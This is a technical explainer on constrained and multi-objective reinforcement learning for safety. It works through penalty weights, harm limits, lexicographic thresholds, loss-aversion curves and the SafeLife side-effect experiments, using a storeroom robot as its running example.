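The λ at which training settles has a useful meaning: it is the number of extra steps that the robot must take, at the margin, to avoid one more unit of harm. Let T*(d) be the lowest average number of steps possible under the limit d, and let λ* be the final weight. The best policy for d also has the lowest total T + λ*H of all policies. If λ* is above zero, it uses its whole allowance, so its total is T*(d) + λ*d. A policy that meets some other limit d′ does at most d′ units of harm, and its total cannot be lower.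 Therefore

T*(d′) ≥ T*(d) − λ* (d′ − d).

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope −λ* that touches the Pareto front at d and never rises above it. If the front is straight or smooth at d, only one such line exists, so the front also has slope −λ* there.

| Harm limit d | Best policy | Average steps | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half middle, half careful | 13 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Always middle | 10 | Anything from 1 to 1.5 |
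| 5 | Five-sixths middle, one-sixth fast | 9 | 1 |
| 7 | Half middle, half fast | 7 | 1 |
| 12 | Always fast | 4 | 0 |

At a harm limit of 4, the front has a corner that lines of several different slopes touch, so more than one penalty weight corresponds to that limit. A limit of 12 doesn't constrain the optimal policy, so the corresponding penalty weight is zero.

The owner can use λ to check whether a limit is sensible. At a limit of 5, allowing one more unit of average harm would save one step per trip, and at a limit of 2 it would save 1.5 steps. An owner who finds either trade-off unreasonable should change the limit.

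### Average harm, harm in a run and harm at a step

A limit on average harm is weak protection against bad single runs. With an average limit of 5, the best policy still does 10 units of harm in one trip out of six. The limit guarantees only that no more than half of all trips do 10 units or more, and a policy that chooses between the fast and careful routes by coin toss reaches that maximum.

The table compares several ways of writing the limit, assuming that each route spreads its harm evenly over its steps.

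| Limit | Best policy | Average steps | Average harm | Trips with more than 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 units on average | Five-sixths middle, one-sixth fast | 9 | 5 | 1 in 6 |
| More than 5 units in at most 10% of trips | 90% middle, 10% fast | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1 in 10 |
| At most 5 units in every trip | Middle | 10 | 4 | None |
| At most 3 units at every step | Fast | 4 | 10 | All |
| At most 0.3 units at every step | Careful | 16 | 0 | None |

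For this robot, applying the limit to every trip instead of to the average adds only one step. A limit on each step does little to prevent harm that builds up. The fast route does 2.5 units of harm at a time, so it stays within a limit of 3 per step but does twice the total harm the owner meant to allow.

To enforce a limit on every run, the designer has to add the harm so far to the state so that the agent can account for how much of its allowance is left. The standard CMDP does not require this. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) objects that the standard CMDP's limits apply only to expected totals, and aims to keep the agent out of forbidden states at all times.

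Rao and colleagues' method learns two values for each action. The safety value reflects the smallest margin by which the agent will avoid failure, and it is negative if the agent will fail. The agent chooses actions using the joint value, which adds up task reward but cannot rise much above the safety value. A large reward therefore cannot offset a future failure, whereas in a weighted sum it could. They prove that the fully trained policy stays safe in a finite problem, even under the worst disturbances. With neural networks in simulated control tasks, they report near-zero violations in testing, so the approximation still allows some violations.

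### Keeping λ steady

The robot in the worked example responded to each change in λ at once. A neural network needs many updates to respond, and by then λ may have moved much too far. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes how harm and λ then oscillate throughout training, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind harm. λ keeps rising as long as harm is above the limit, so it peaks just as harm falls back to the limit. The excessive penalty then drives harm well below the limit, λ falls, and harm rises again.

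Control engineers know this pattern from controllers that react only to the accumulated error. Their usual remedy is a PID controller, which reacts to three quantities:

λ = K_P δ + K_I (sum of past δ) + K_D (latest change in δ)

Here δ is harm minus the limit. The proportional term, K_P δ, raises the penalty as soon as harm exceeds the limit and removes the increase when harm falls back to the limit. The derivative term, scaled by K_D, raises the penalty while harm is still climbing towards the limit. The 2020 paper found that this damped the swings and made the results less sensitive to settings.

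The designer now has to choose three gains. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of simulated tasks for testing constrained methods, λ oscillates if K_P is too large and responds slowly if K_P is too small. If K_D is too large, λ reacts to noise, and if K_I is too large, it reacts too much to old errors. A low starting value of λ also delays the search for safe policies.

When the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe, the sum of past errors grows very large before the agent learns to be careful. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a moving average. If harm exceeds the limit by 5 units for 100 updates, the plain sum reaches 500. If harm then falls to 1 unit below the limit, the sum takes another 500 updates to return to zero, and the agent stays over-cautious throughout. A moving average that gives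 each new error a weight of 0.1 never exceeds 5 and drops below zero 18 updates after harm falls.

The moving average also loses past errors that are still needed. If harm stays exactly at the limit, δ is zero, so the average and λ both decay to zero. But the robot needs λ = 1 to stay at its limit of 5, and this rule keeps λ at 1 only if harm stays slightly above 5. The designer may therefore have to set the limit slightly below the true requirement.

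Girstl and colleagues deal with a different source of delay. If a network learns the value of reward minus λ times harm, its estimates become out of date whenever λ changes. They instead estimate future reward and future harm separately and combine the two only when the agent chooses an action, so a new λ takes effect immediately.

The new method was tested in a maze where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 0.01 for each step and incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside a marked zone. The cost limit was 5, the discount factor was 0.99, and every method ran with ten random seeds. The new method performed about as well as established constrained algorithms, and it adapted within a few interactions when the zones moved.

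A first guess at λ can also be far off in that maze. Ignoring discounting, a five-step detour that avoids one step in the zone lowers the task reward by 0.05, so it becomes worthwhile once λ exceeds 0.05. If the first guess were λ = 1, the agent would accept a detour of up to 100 steps to avoid that one step, even though the whole trip can be made in fewer.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Another way to avoid swings in λ is to have no λ that carries over from one update to the next. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, handles the limit inside each update. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, class it as a "primal" method, one that works on the policy alone. At each update, the algorithm solves a small problem:

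maximise over Δ: g·Δ subject to V_H(π) + b·Δ ≤ d, with the new policy close to the old one

Δ is the change in the policy's parameters, g is the direction that raises reward fastest, and b describes how harm responds to a small change. The step must stay within the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the old one, because g and b give straight-line approximations of reward and harm that are reliable only there. After solving the problem, the algorithm checks the proposed step against its estimates and shortens it if necessary.

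Suppose the robot chooses between the fast and middle routes, taking the fast one with probability p, and the trust region allows p to change by at most 0.05 per update. Average harm is 4 + 6p. If the robot starts at p = 0.1, it moves to 0.15, and then the constraint stops it at 0.167, where average harm reaches the limit of 5. If it starts at p = 0.5, average harm is 7, and because p can fall by only 0.05 per update, the robot stays over the limit until the seventh update.

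Harm changes linearly with p in this example, but it does not in a neural network. The algorithm also has to estimate V_H and b from a sample of runs. For both reasons, a step that looks safe may exceed the limit. When CPO is over the limit, it cuts harm as fast as possible, which can trap it in a poor policy, as Wagner and colleagues showed with their two-state example.

Later methods use the same idea for several task objectives. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2025) checks the limits at every update. If the policy approximately meets them all, the update improves the objectives together. Otherwise, the update only tries to correct a limit that the policy has broken. Kim and colleagues turn the objectives into constraints too, requiring each update to improve every objective by an amount that depends on the user's weights. They report that their method met the limits on all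 their test tasks.

### Why agents break the limit while learning

A CMDP's limit applies to the policy that training produces, but the agent has to try many others first. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) describes how the usual algorithms start from a random policy and adjust it step by step, so the total harm done in training depends on every policy along the way. The agent's estimates of harm are least reliable early on, when it knows least about the states it is visiting.

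Some violation is almost unavoidable with the Lagrangian method. Each update adds α times the excess harm to λ, so if λ starts at 0, it can reach 1 only after the agent has exceeded the limit by a total of 1/α units. With α = 0.06, that is about 17 units. If each update averages the harm over 100 trips, the actual excess harm is about 1,700 units. A higher α reduces this harm but makes the later swings wider. Starting with a high λ avoids much of the early harm but makes the robot more careful than necessary at first.

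Mani and colleagues try to reduce harm during training by making each update pessimistic. Before changing the policy, their algorithm finds a similar policy that performs worse and uses it to choose the direction of the update. In a simplified case, they show that this gives more influence to rare unsafe actions and less to actions that are already safe. In simulated robot tasks, the method lowered the total number of failures, made extremely harmful runs rarer, and improved task performance. It doesn't guarantee that any particular policy meets the limit.

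### Learning with zero violations

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) give such a guarantee for problems with several task objectives. They object to treating safety as one more objective, because the policy's safety then depends on the weights and isn't guaranteed. The robot that switched to the fast route at λ = 1.1 is an example.

They also warn against finding the Pareto front for the task objectives alone and then deleting the unsafe policies. Suppose the owner wants short trips and low battery use, and battery use is proportional to the number of steps. The fast route is best on both counts, so it is the only route on that front. If no trip may do more than 5 units of harm, the fast route exceeds the limit, and deleting it leaves nothing, even though the middle route is safe. The designer needs the safe Pareto front, which contains the results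 of all safe policies that no other safe policy dominates. For a robot that keeps to one route, that front contains only the middle route.

The warning doesn't apply if the designer included harm as an objective when drawing the front. Any policy that dominates a safe one does no more harm, so it is also safe. Deleting the unsafe policies from a front for time, battery use and harm therefore loses no result the owner would want. The objection to relying on weights still stands, because training for a chosen set of weights gives no protection until someone has measured the harm.

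Their algorithm has to explore without knowing which actions are harmful, and it does so with the help of a policy already known to be safe. In each episode it goes through these steps:

1. Use the data so far to calculate a plausible range for every reward, harm and transition probability.
2. Find a promising candidate policy by assuming that rewards are at the high end of their ranges, which encourages the agent to try what it knows little about.
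3. Calculate the most harm the candidate could do if the harms and transitions were as bad as the data allow.
4. Toss a weighted coin and run either the known safe policy or the candidate for the whole episode.

The probability of running the safe policy is just high enough to keep average harm within the limit in the worst case:

ψ = (worst-case harm of the candidate − d) / (worst-case harm of the candidate − harm of the safe policy)

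If the candidate meets the limit even in the worst case, ψ, the probability of using the known safe policy, is zero. Suppose the safe policy is the careful route and the limit is 5 units of damage. If the candidate, given the data so far, could do as much as 20 units, the robot takes the careful route 75% of the time. When the worst case falls to 10 units, the robot takes that route 50% of the time, and at 5 units it no longer needs to.

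Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs and the one it finally returns have zero violation, meaning that each policy's expected harm stays within the limit. If the candidate really does 20 units of harm, the robot will do 20 units in a quarter of its trips, and the guarantee will still hold. Their version for limits at each step also averages over runs. Under the five-in-six mixture, expected harm at the first step is 0.75 units, which is within a limit of 1 per step even though a sixth of the trips do 2.5 units at that step.

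The gap between the final policy and the best safe policy, measured with smooth Chebyshev scalarisation, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes, so halving the gap takes four times as many episodes. A second algorithm explores once, without knowing the user's weights, then uses the stored data to calculate a policy for any weights. Its error shrinks as 1/√T + 1/√K, where K is the number of planning steps.

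These rates leave out large multipliers. One is the squared ratio of the largest possible harm to the margin between the safe policy and the limit. Halving the margin quadruples this multiplier, and when it dominates the bound, reaching the same accuracy takes sixteen times as many episodes. For example, a storeroom might have 100 squares, 4 moves, 20-step trips, at most 1 unit of harm per step and a safe policy 5 units below the limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the largest possible error only after about 160 trillion trips. Bounds like this are often far too pessimistic, but Li and colleagues ran no experiments that would show by how much.

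A simple controller can be enough to meet the need for a known safe policy. Li and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could use a slow, rule-based one that puts avoiding collisions first. If the designer knows that a policy is safe but not how much harm it does, the agent can run it repeatedly to find out without violations. In the storeroom above, with a million trips planned and a 5% chance of error allowed, this would take at most about 2,300 trips by their formula.

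If no safe policy is known, the agent has to find one by trial and error and may break the limit while doing so, but the total violation stays below a constant however long training continues. The theory also requires the safe policy's harm to be strictly below the limit. That rules out a limit of zero, which many people would ask for first, because no policy can cause less than zero harm.

### What a limit leaves open

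The main advantage of a limit is that the owner can state it in units of harm. Unlike the penalty weight λ, a limit doesn't have to change when the designer rescales the reward. An inspector can also check whether the system stays within the limit by measuring harm, without knowing the reward.

But a limit doesn't discourage harm below it. Suppose no trip may do more than 5 units of harm, and the owner opens a new route that takes 11 steps and does none. The robot will stay on the middle route and do 4 units of harm to save one step. Adding a small penalty to the limit corrects this. At 0.3 per unit, the middle route's total is 11.2, compared with 11 for the new route, so the robot takes the new one. Designers need both a limit and a penalty if they care about every unit of harm but also have an amount they can't exceed.

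A limit can also cause an abrupt change in behavior when harm rises slightly above it. With a limit of 5 units of harm per trip and only the three original routes, the extra goods that raise the middle route's harm from 4 to 6 force the robot onto the careful route, which lengthens the trip from 10 steps to 16. If the limit were 6, the robot could stay on the middle route and avoid the delay. Those 6 extra steps are hard to justify if 5 was just an arbitrary round number.

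Sometimes no policy can meet the limit. Suppose the careful route is closed, the robot has to deliver, and the limit is 3 units. The middle route exceeds the limit by 1 unit on every trip, so λ keeps rising by 0.06 per trip. If λ keeps rising while harm stays level, the limit may be impossible to meet, or the agent may have failed to find a policy that meets it. A designer can cap λ, which in effect turns the limit back into a penalty whenever the agent cannot meet it.

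Replacing λ with d still requires a value judgement. Somebody has to justify accepting 5 units but not 6, and the slope of the front at each limit implies how much extra time is acceptable to avoid another unit. People may simply find the limit easier to discuss.

### When the limit is not yet settled

An owner who hasn't decided on a safety limit would have to train a new policy for each limit they are considering. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki et al., 2022) avoids this by treating reward and harm as separate objectives and learning which weights between them satisfy the limit. One of its algorithms learns a set of policies that satisfy constraints, for cases where the exact limit isn't known in advance.

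For the storeroom, this means finding the relevant part of the front and reading off the answer. With all three routes known, a limit of 5 gives the five-in-six mixture. If the owner later lowers the limit to 3, the robot needs no further training. It can take the middle route three times in four and the careful route otherwise, which averages 11.5 steps. IPRO, from Röpke and colleagues, does the reverse, solving constrained problems to find the front.

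Learning the weights and the policy together has drawbacks. Kim and colleagues point out that adjusting the weight on harm until the agent meets the limit amounts to the Lagrangian method, so a mistake in either the weights or the policy can cause errors in the other. Gu and colleagues add that Huang's approach relies heavily on estimates of future reward and harm, which may be wrong about which weights are safe. In their simulated robot tasks, their method of switching between improving the objectives and correcting broken limits balanced reward and violations better.

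## What if safety comes first, or losses count for more than gains?

An owner who can't name a penalty weight or a harm limit may say that safety comes first. This is a strict priority order, in which a lower objective only breaks exact ties. Researchers call it lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way. The storeroom robot takes the careful route if harm comes first and the fast route if time does. It doesn't take the middle route under either order, because that route isn't the best on either objective.

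Under a strict order, a tiny gain in safety outweighs any amount of task success. Suppose the careful route scuffs a box, which counts as 0.01 units of harm, and a new route takes 500 steps and causes no harm. The robot takes the new route, which is 484 steps longer, to avoid a scuff. A weighted sum would make that choice only if λ were above 48,400, and a longer detour would need a larger λ. Harm estimates learned from experience also rarely tie exactly, so the robot may never consider time, and a small error in the estimates can decide the route.

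### Thresholds and slack

Thresholded lexicographic ordering, which Gábor and colleagues proposed in 1998, gives safety priority only up to a set level. As Dornheim (2022) explains in *gTLO*, the agent clips each value at its threshold τ before comparing:

min(Vᵢ(π), τᵢ)

The last objective in the order has no threshold. If the robot's threshold is 5 units of harm, the harm returns of −10, −4 and 0 become −10, −5 and −5. The middle and careful routes now tie on safety, and the robot takes the middle one because it is faster.

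For a robot that keeps to one route, a harm limit of 5 gives the same answer. The two rules differ when no policy can reach the required level. If the careful route is closed and the required level is 3, the constrained problem has no solution, but the thresholded order still selects the middle route because it is the less harmful of the two that remain. A threshold can also select a route in a nonconvex part of the Pareto front. With a threshold of 7, the robot takes the changed middle route (10 steps, 6 units), which no penalty weight would select.

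Slack softens a strict order by letting the higher-ranked objective lose a stated amount. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, put the task first and side effects second. The agent minimises side effects among the policies that satisfy

V*(task) − V(task, π) ≤ δ

where V*(task) is the best possible task return and δ is the slack. Their example is a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. If going around the rug takes ten times as long, the owner may prefer some dirt. They intend the method for side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, so it is a poor fit for an owner who means "safety first" literally.

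| Rule | Setting | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order, harm first | None | Careful |
| Strict order, time first | None | Fast |
| Threshold on harm | Below 4 units | Careful |
| Threshold on harm | From 4 to just under 10 units | Middle |
| Threshold on harm | 10 units or more | Fast |
| Slack on time | Below 6 steps | Fast |
| Slack on time | From 6 to just under 12 steps | Middle |
| Slack on time | 12 steps or more | Careful |

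Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. The algorithm finds the best task return, disables every action that causes a side effect, solves the problem again and takes the difference between the two returns. For the robot, the slack is 16 − 4 = 12 steps. If no solution remains, the side effects are unavoidable and the owner has to choose δ.

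Their method will use the whole slack for even a slight improvement. With a slack of 11 steps, the robot would leave the middle route for one that took 15 steps and did 3.9 units of harm. Strict priority has the same problem, but here the slack caps the loss.

The agent also has to learn what counts as a side effect, since its designers may have overlooked the rug. In simulated box-pushing and driving tasks, Saisubramanian and colleagues found that the agent could learn this from human corrections with relatively little feedback. Demonstrations worked less well, and more demonstrations didn't always help, because the agent learned nothing about situations the demonstrator never visited.

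Slack is harder to enforce than to state. To guarantee that the total discounted loss stays within the slack δ, a standard algorithm lets each action lose at most (1 − γ)δ, which adds up to δ if lost on every step forever. At γ = 0.95, the careful route's discounted step penalty is about 7.5 higher than the fast route's, so δ must be at least 7.5 to allow the careful route. With δ at 7.5, each action may lose only about 0.37. But the robot commits to the whole 7.5 in one choice at the junction, so the algorithm forbids the careful route even though it fits within the slack. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes slacks that carry a guarantee as generally too tight to express what users want. Planners can ignore the bound on single actions, which sometimes works well but gives up the guarantee.

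The right order of priorities may also vary by location. A robot might put safety first near people and speed first in an empty aisle. If neighbouring squares have different orders, the robot could go back and forth between them. *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) describes a planning framework that lets the order change and guarantees policies without these cycles.

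### Low-impact agents

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, used thresholded orders to build agents that do their task without disturbing their surroundings more than necessary. They wanted a measure of impact that didn't require the designer to list every kind of damage. Their measure gives each state a potential Φ, which is lower when the surroundings have changed more from how the agent found them. Without discounting, the impact reward for a step is the change in potential:

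R(impact) = Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

These changes add up to the difference between the final state and the first. A robot that moves a crate and puts it back gets −1 and then +1, for a total of 0, while one that leaves the crate out of place gets −1. The agent therefore has a reason to undo its changes.

The measure also saves memory. An agent with a threshold on total harm normally has to keep a running total, as it does under a limit on every run. With a potential, the agent can calculate its past impact from the current state.

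Measuring change from a starting state also has drawbacks. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that a similar measure may penalise changes that people welcome. Other impact measures, such as attainable utility preservation, compare what the agent can achieve before and after an action.

One of the test worlds, breakable bottles, shows how a threshold can stop an agent from acting. The agent fetches bottles from one end of a five-square corridor and delivers them to the other. It can carry two at a time, but then each of the three squares in between brings a 10% chance of dropping one, so a trip with two bottles breaks one about 27% of the time.

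Once the agent has picked up both bottles, it can't put one down. If the 27% risk exceeds the threshold, standing still is the only acceptable choice. The time penalty keeps growing, but it matters only when choosing between equally safe actions. Early in training, exploratory actions often put the agent in this position. As it explores less, it learns to carry one bottle at a time and no longer gets stuck.

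Thresholds can cause a similar failure when the task comes first. Tercan and Prabhu describe a maze in which the agent's first priority is to reach the goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles on the way. With discounting, only the last move before the goal has a value that meets the threshold. Every earlier move falls short, so the agent considers only the goal and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every move that keeps the goal within reach has the same full value, so the agent can wander forever.

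Their alternative changes the policy directly. Each update improves the most important objective still below its threshold, using only directions that should not worsen the objectives ranked above it. The method isn't yet reliable, but it can solve problems that the older one can't. In a maze where the older method fails to reach the goal, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In another maze, where avoiding bad tiles came first, 7 of 10 did.

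### Curves in place of thresholds

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, replaced the threshold with a smooth curve on which losses count for more than gains. Their main function is split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA):

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) if x ≤ 0

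The agent applies f to its estimated return on each objective and adds the results. A gain of 3 is worth ln 4 = 1.39, while a loss of 3 costs e³ − 1 = 19.1. A serious loss on one objective therefore outweighs ordinary gains on the others, but the task always carries some weight. They also tested three related functions:

- Exponential loss aversion (ELA): 1 − exp(−x) for gains and losses alike. No gain can be worth more than 1.
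- Linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA): x + 1 − exp(−x), which keeps growing with large gains.
- Squared error based alignment (SEBA): x for the task and −x² for harm.

In Doors, another of the test worlds, the agent can take a corridor in 10 moves, go through the doors in 6, or go through and close them behind it in 8. It earns 50 for arriving and loses 1 for each move before that. Its impact is −1 if it leaves a door open.

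| Trip | Task | Impact | Plain sum | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 41 | 0 | 41 | 3.74 |
| Through the doors, left open | 45 | −1 | 44 | 2.11 |
| Through the doors, closed again | 43 | 0 | 43 | 3.78 |

The plain sum favours leaving the doors open, and SFELLA favours closing them. The trained agents behaved accordingly.

### The bottle experiments

Smith and colleagues compared the functions with the thresholded agent in four small grid worlds. Besides breakable bottles and Doors, they used a version of the bottles task in which the agent can pick dropped bottles up again, and Sokoban, in which it has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box into a corner is quick but irreversible. Each agent trained for 5,000 runs, and they repeated the whole experiment 100 times. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measured how well it did what the designers wanted. For example, each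 bottle left on the floor reduced the score by 50.

The table gives the average hidden score during training. The last column is a weighted sum in which impact counts a hundred times as much.

| World | SFELLA | Thresholded order | Plain sum | Sum with impact × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 6.05 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 27.42 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 3.95 |
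| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 10.86 |

SFELLA's clearest advantage was in the breakable bottles environment, where the thresholded agent learned slowly and unevenly. By the end of training, both agents had learned to carry one bottle at a time and scored the same, but SFELLA had made fewer mistakes while learning. That matters for a robot that has to learn while it works. In Sokoban, SFELLA's final policies averaged about 4, against 40 for the thresholded agent. Smith and colleagues suggest that in Sokoban the agent may need to get safety right before it pursues the task.

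The last column weakens the case for both methods. A single large penalty weight of 100 beat the thresholded agent in all four worlds, though only narrowly in three, and either beat SFELLA or came close in each. Nobody would have known beforehand that 100 was a good weight, but the threshold had also been tuned to these worlds.

SFELLA should therefore have an advantage when nobody has tuned the reward scales. To test this, Smith and colleagues multiplied either the task reward or the impact reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 in each world. When they rescaled the task reward, SFELLA did significantly better than the thresholded agent in 10 of 16 cases and worse in 5. When they rescaled the impact reward, it did better in 6 and worse in 2.

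The Doors figures explain one of the successes. With impact scaled to a tenth of its original size, closing the doors still gives the higher SFELLA total, 3.78 against 3.72. The thresholded agent left them open, presumably because its threshold was set for the original units and the impact no longer crossed it. At a hundredth, SFELLA also favours leaving them open. Multiplying impact by 100 in breakable bottles cut SFELLA's score from 6.54 to −3.49, because the exponential makes even a modest risk of breakage count as an enormous loss.

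Another test supports the idea that smoothness helps. Rounding impact to whole numbers before applying the curve lowered SFELLA's score in breakable bottles from about 6.6 to 4.1, but raised it slightly in unbreakable bottles.

Smith and colleagues also applied the curve to each reward as it arrived. SFELLA then lost its lead in breakable bottles and did much worse than the thresholded agent in Doors. Curving each reward changes which policy is best, whereas they had expected it to affect mainly how fast the agent learns. The penalty for opening a door becomes 1.72 and the reward for closing it only 0.69, so undoing a change no longer cancels its penalty. Each step's penalty also grows from 1 to 1.72. The total is now about −6.4 if the agent leaves the doors open, and −9.1 or less if it closes them.

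### Where zero lies

Curves may suit a designer who doesn't know the right threshold or who wants priority to fade gradually. SFELLA removes the threshold, but its results still depend on the unit chosen for each objective and on the zero point. The unit determines how far along the curve an outcome falls, and the zero point determines whether the outcome counts as a gain or a loss.

Suppose the storeroom robot's task score is a bonus for arriving minus the number of steps. Every route earns the same bonus, so the size of the bonus doesn't affect which route has the highest weighted sum.

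| Arrival bonus | Unit of harm | Fast | Middle | Careful | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Single units | −22,023 | −51.2 | 1.61 | Careful |
| 20 | Tens | 1.11 | 1.91 | 1.61 | Middle |
| 20 | Hundreds | 2.73 | 2.36 | 1.61 | Fast |
| 0 | Tens | −55.3 | −22,026 | −8,886,110 | Fast |
| 100 | Tens | 2.86 | 4.02 | 4.44 | Careful |

Changing either the unit or the bonus alone can produce any of the three routes. With no bonus, the steps count as losses, which weigh so heavily against long trips that the robot takes the most harmful route. With a bonus of 100, all the task scores are so high on the logarithmic part of the curve that 12 steps hardly matter.

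Smith and colleagues knew about the problem with scale. They designed the curves for values mostly between −3 and 3, and suggest multiplying each objective by a factor that brings it into that range. They also define zero as the value of taking no action. This works well for harm, since no harm is a natural zero. Time has no natural zero unless the designer can say how late the robot may arrive before the trip isn't worth making.

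SEBA avoids the zero problem for the task because it doesn't curve the task score, but it still needs a scale for harm. If the robot minimises T + kH², the original middle route is best for k between about 0.07 and 0.375. In relative terms, that range is much wider than the range of 1 to 1.5 for λ in a weighted sum. SEBA can also select the changed middle route, for k between about 0.09 and 0.17. A curve can therefore make compromises easier to find, but somebody still has to choose k.

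Curves and thresholds both suit objectives where more is always better or always worse. Some quantities, such as a room's temperature or a battery's charge, have a target. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024; revised November 2025) provides grid worlds for testing agents on such targets, on goals with diminishing returns and on shared resources. The benchmarks are meant to expose agents that keep maximising something they already have enough of, or that pursue one objective at the expense of the rest.

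### Rare harm and memory

A curve gives less protection against rare harm if the agent applies it to averages, as SFELLA does in the main experiments. A 1% chance of 10 units of harm averages 0.1 units, which the curve turns into a penalty of only 0.105. If the agent applied the curve to each run and then averaged the results, the penalty would be about 220. An owner who fears rare disasters needs the second calculation, which is the criterion based on single runs (ESR).

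*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary learning algorithms can choose a worse action because they average outcomes before calculating utility. In its example, utility is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes have a utility of 9. But the agent stores only their average, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5, so it prefers another action that always gives (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. In tests with learning rates of 0.7 or lower, all but one of the trained agents settled on this worse action.

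An agent that counts each further unit of harm more heavily than the last needs a running total of harm, just as an agent with a threshold does. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that an agent whose choices depend on its rewards so far must keep receiving rewards while it works, whereas an ordinary agent can stop receiving them once training ends. The storeroom robot would therefore need a way to measure harm on every delivery, even if its designer had planned to measure it only in the laboratory.

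## What happens in experiments when the penalty for harm is raised?

In the storeroom, raising λ moves the robot from the fast route to the middle one and then to the careful one, and harm falls each time. Because the objective is a weighted sum, a perfectly trained agent would never do more harm under a larger penalty weight. In experiments, however, agents have sometimes done more damage under a larger penalty, and many have stopped acting. When damage rises with λ, either training failed to find the best policy or the penalty measured something other than the damage.

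### Three SafeLife tasks

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced grid worlds for testing whether agents damage things that don't affect their reward. The squares hold living and dead cells that follow Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes to life when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. The agent can add or remove cells next to it, and a single change may spread a long way. It earns three points for each cell it adds to a blue goal area, one point for each red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. Green patterns often stand in its way, but they don't affect the reward, so without a penalty the agent has no reason to spare them.

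Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing the level after the agent's run with the same level left alone for equally long. Some levels contain generators that produce new cells at random, so they average over 1,000 further steps in each case. The score is the lowest possible total for the changes needed to make one set of green cells match the other. Moving a cell by one square counts as 0.20, moving it by five squares counts as 0.76, and adding or removing a cell counts as 1.

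A later sweep of penalty weights, in Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, covered three SafeLife tasks and combined the results into one number:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for all 1,000 steps scores 0. If reward and side effects are measured as fractions of their maximum, damaging a tenth of the green patterns subtracts 20 points, as much as completing 27% of the task adds.

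In pattern creation, where the agent fills in the blue areas, every agent scored below zero, which is worse than if it had stood still. Some earned a fairly high reward and others had few side effects, but none achieved both.

Pattern removal was easier, and most agents scored well above zero. Changing the penalty weight had little effect while the weight was small. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to almost nothing because the agents had stopped attempting the task. Because performance fell before safety improved, intermediate weights gave poor results on both. A dent in the Pareto front can also make behaviour jump from one extreme to the other, but a well-trained agent would be on the front both before and after the jump.

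In the navigation task, the agent only has to reach the exit, either through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that generators soon restore. This sweep varied the discount factor γ as well as the penalty weight λ, because discounting makes a distant exit worth less, but γ had little effect on the score. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, though many remained, and the agents did not reliably learn to take the yellow path at any penalty weight.

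The tables in *SafeLife 1.0* help explain these failures. The last column below applies the later sweep's formula to the 2019 averages, counting only damage to green patterns.

| Task | Penalty weight | Share of task completed | Damage to green patterns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, no generators | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 26 |
| | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 36 |
| | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 31 |
| Removal, with generators | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 23 |
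| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 7 |
| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 2 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −1 |
| Creation, with generators | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | −15 |
| | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | −15 |
| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.23 | −24 |
| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | −12 |

A moderate penalty improved the removal score from 26 to 36 when there were no generators, but every penalty lowered the score when there were. This is because the agent lost λ for each square that no longer matched its starting state, even if the agent hadn't changed it, and got λ back for restoring the square. The agent was therefore penalized for every cell that a generator produced.

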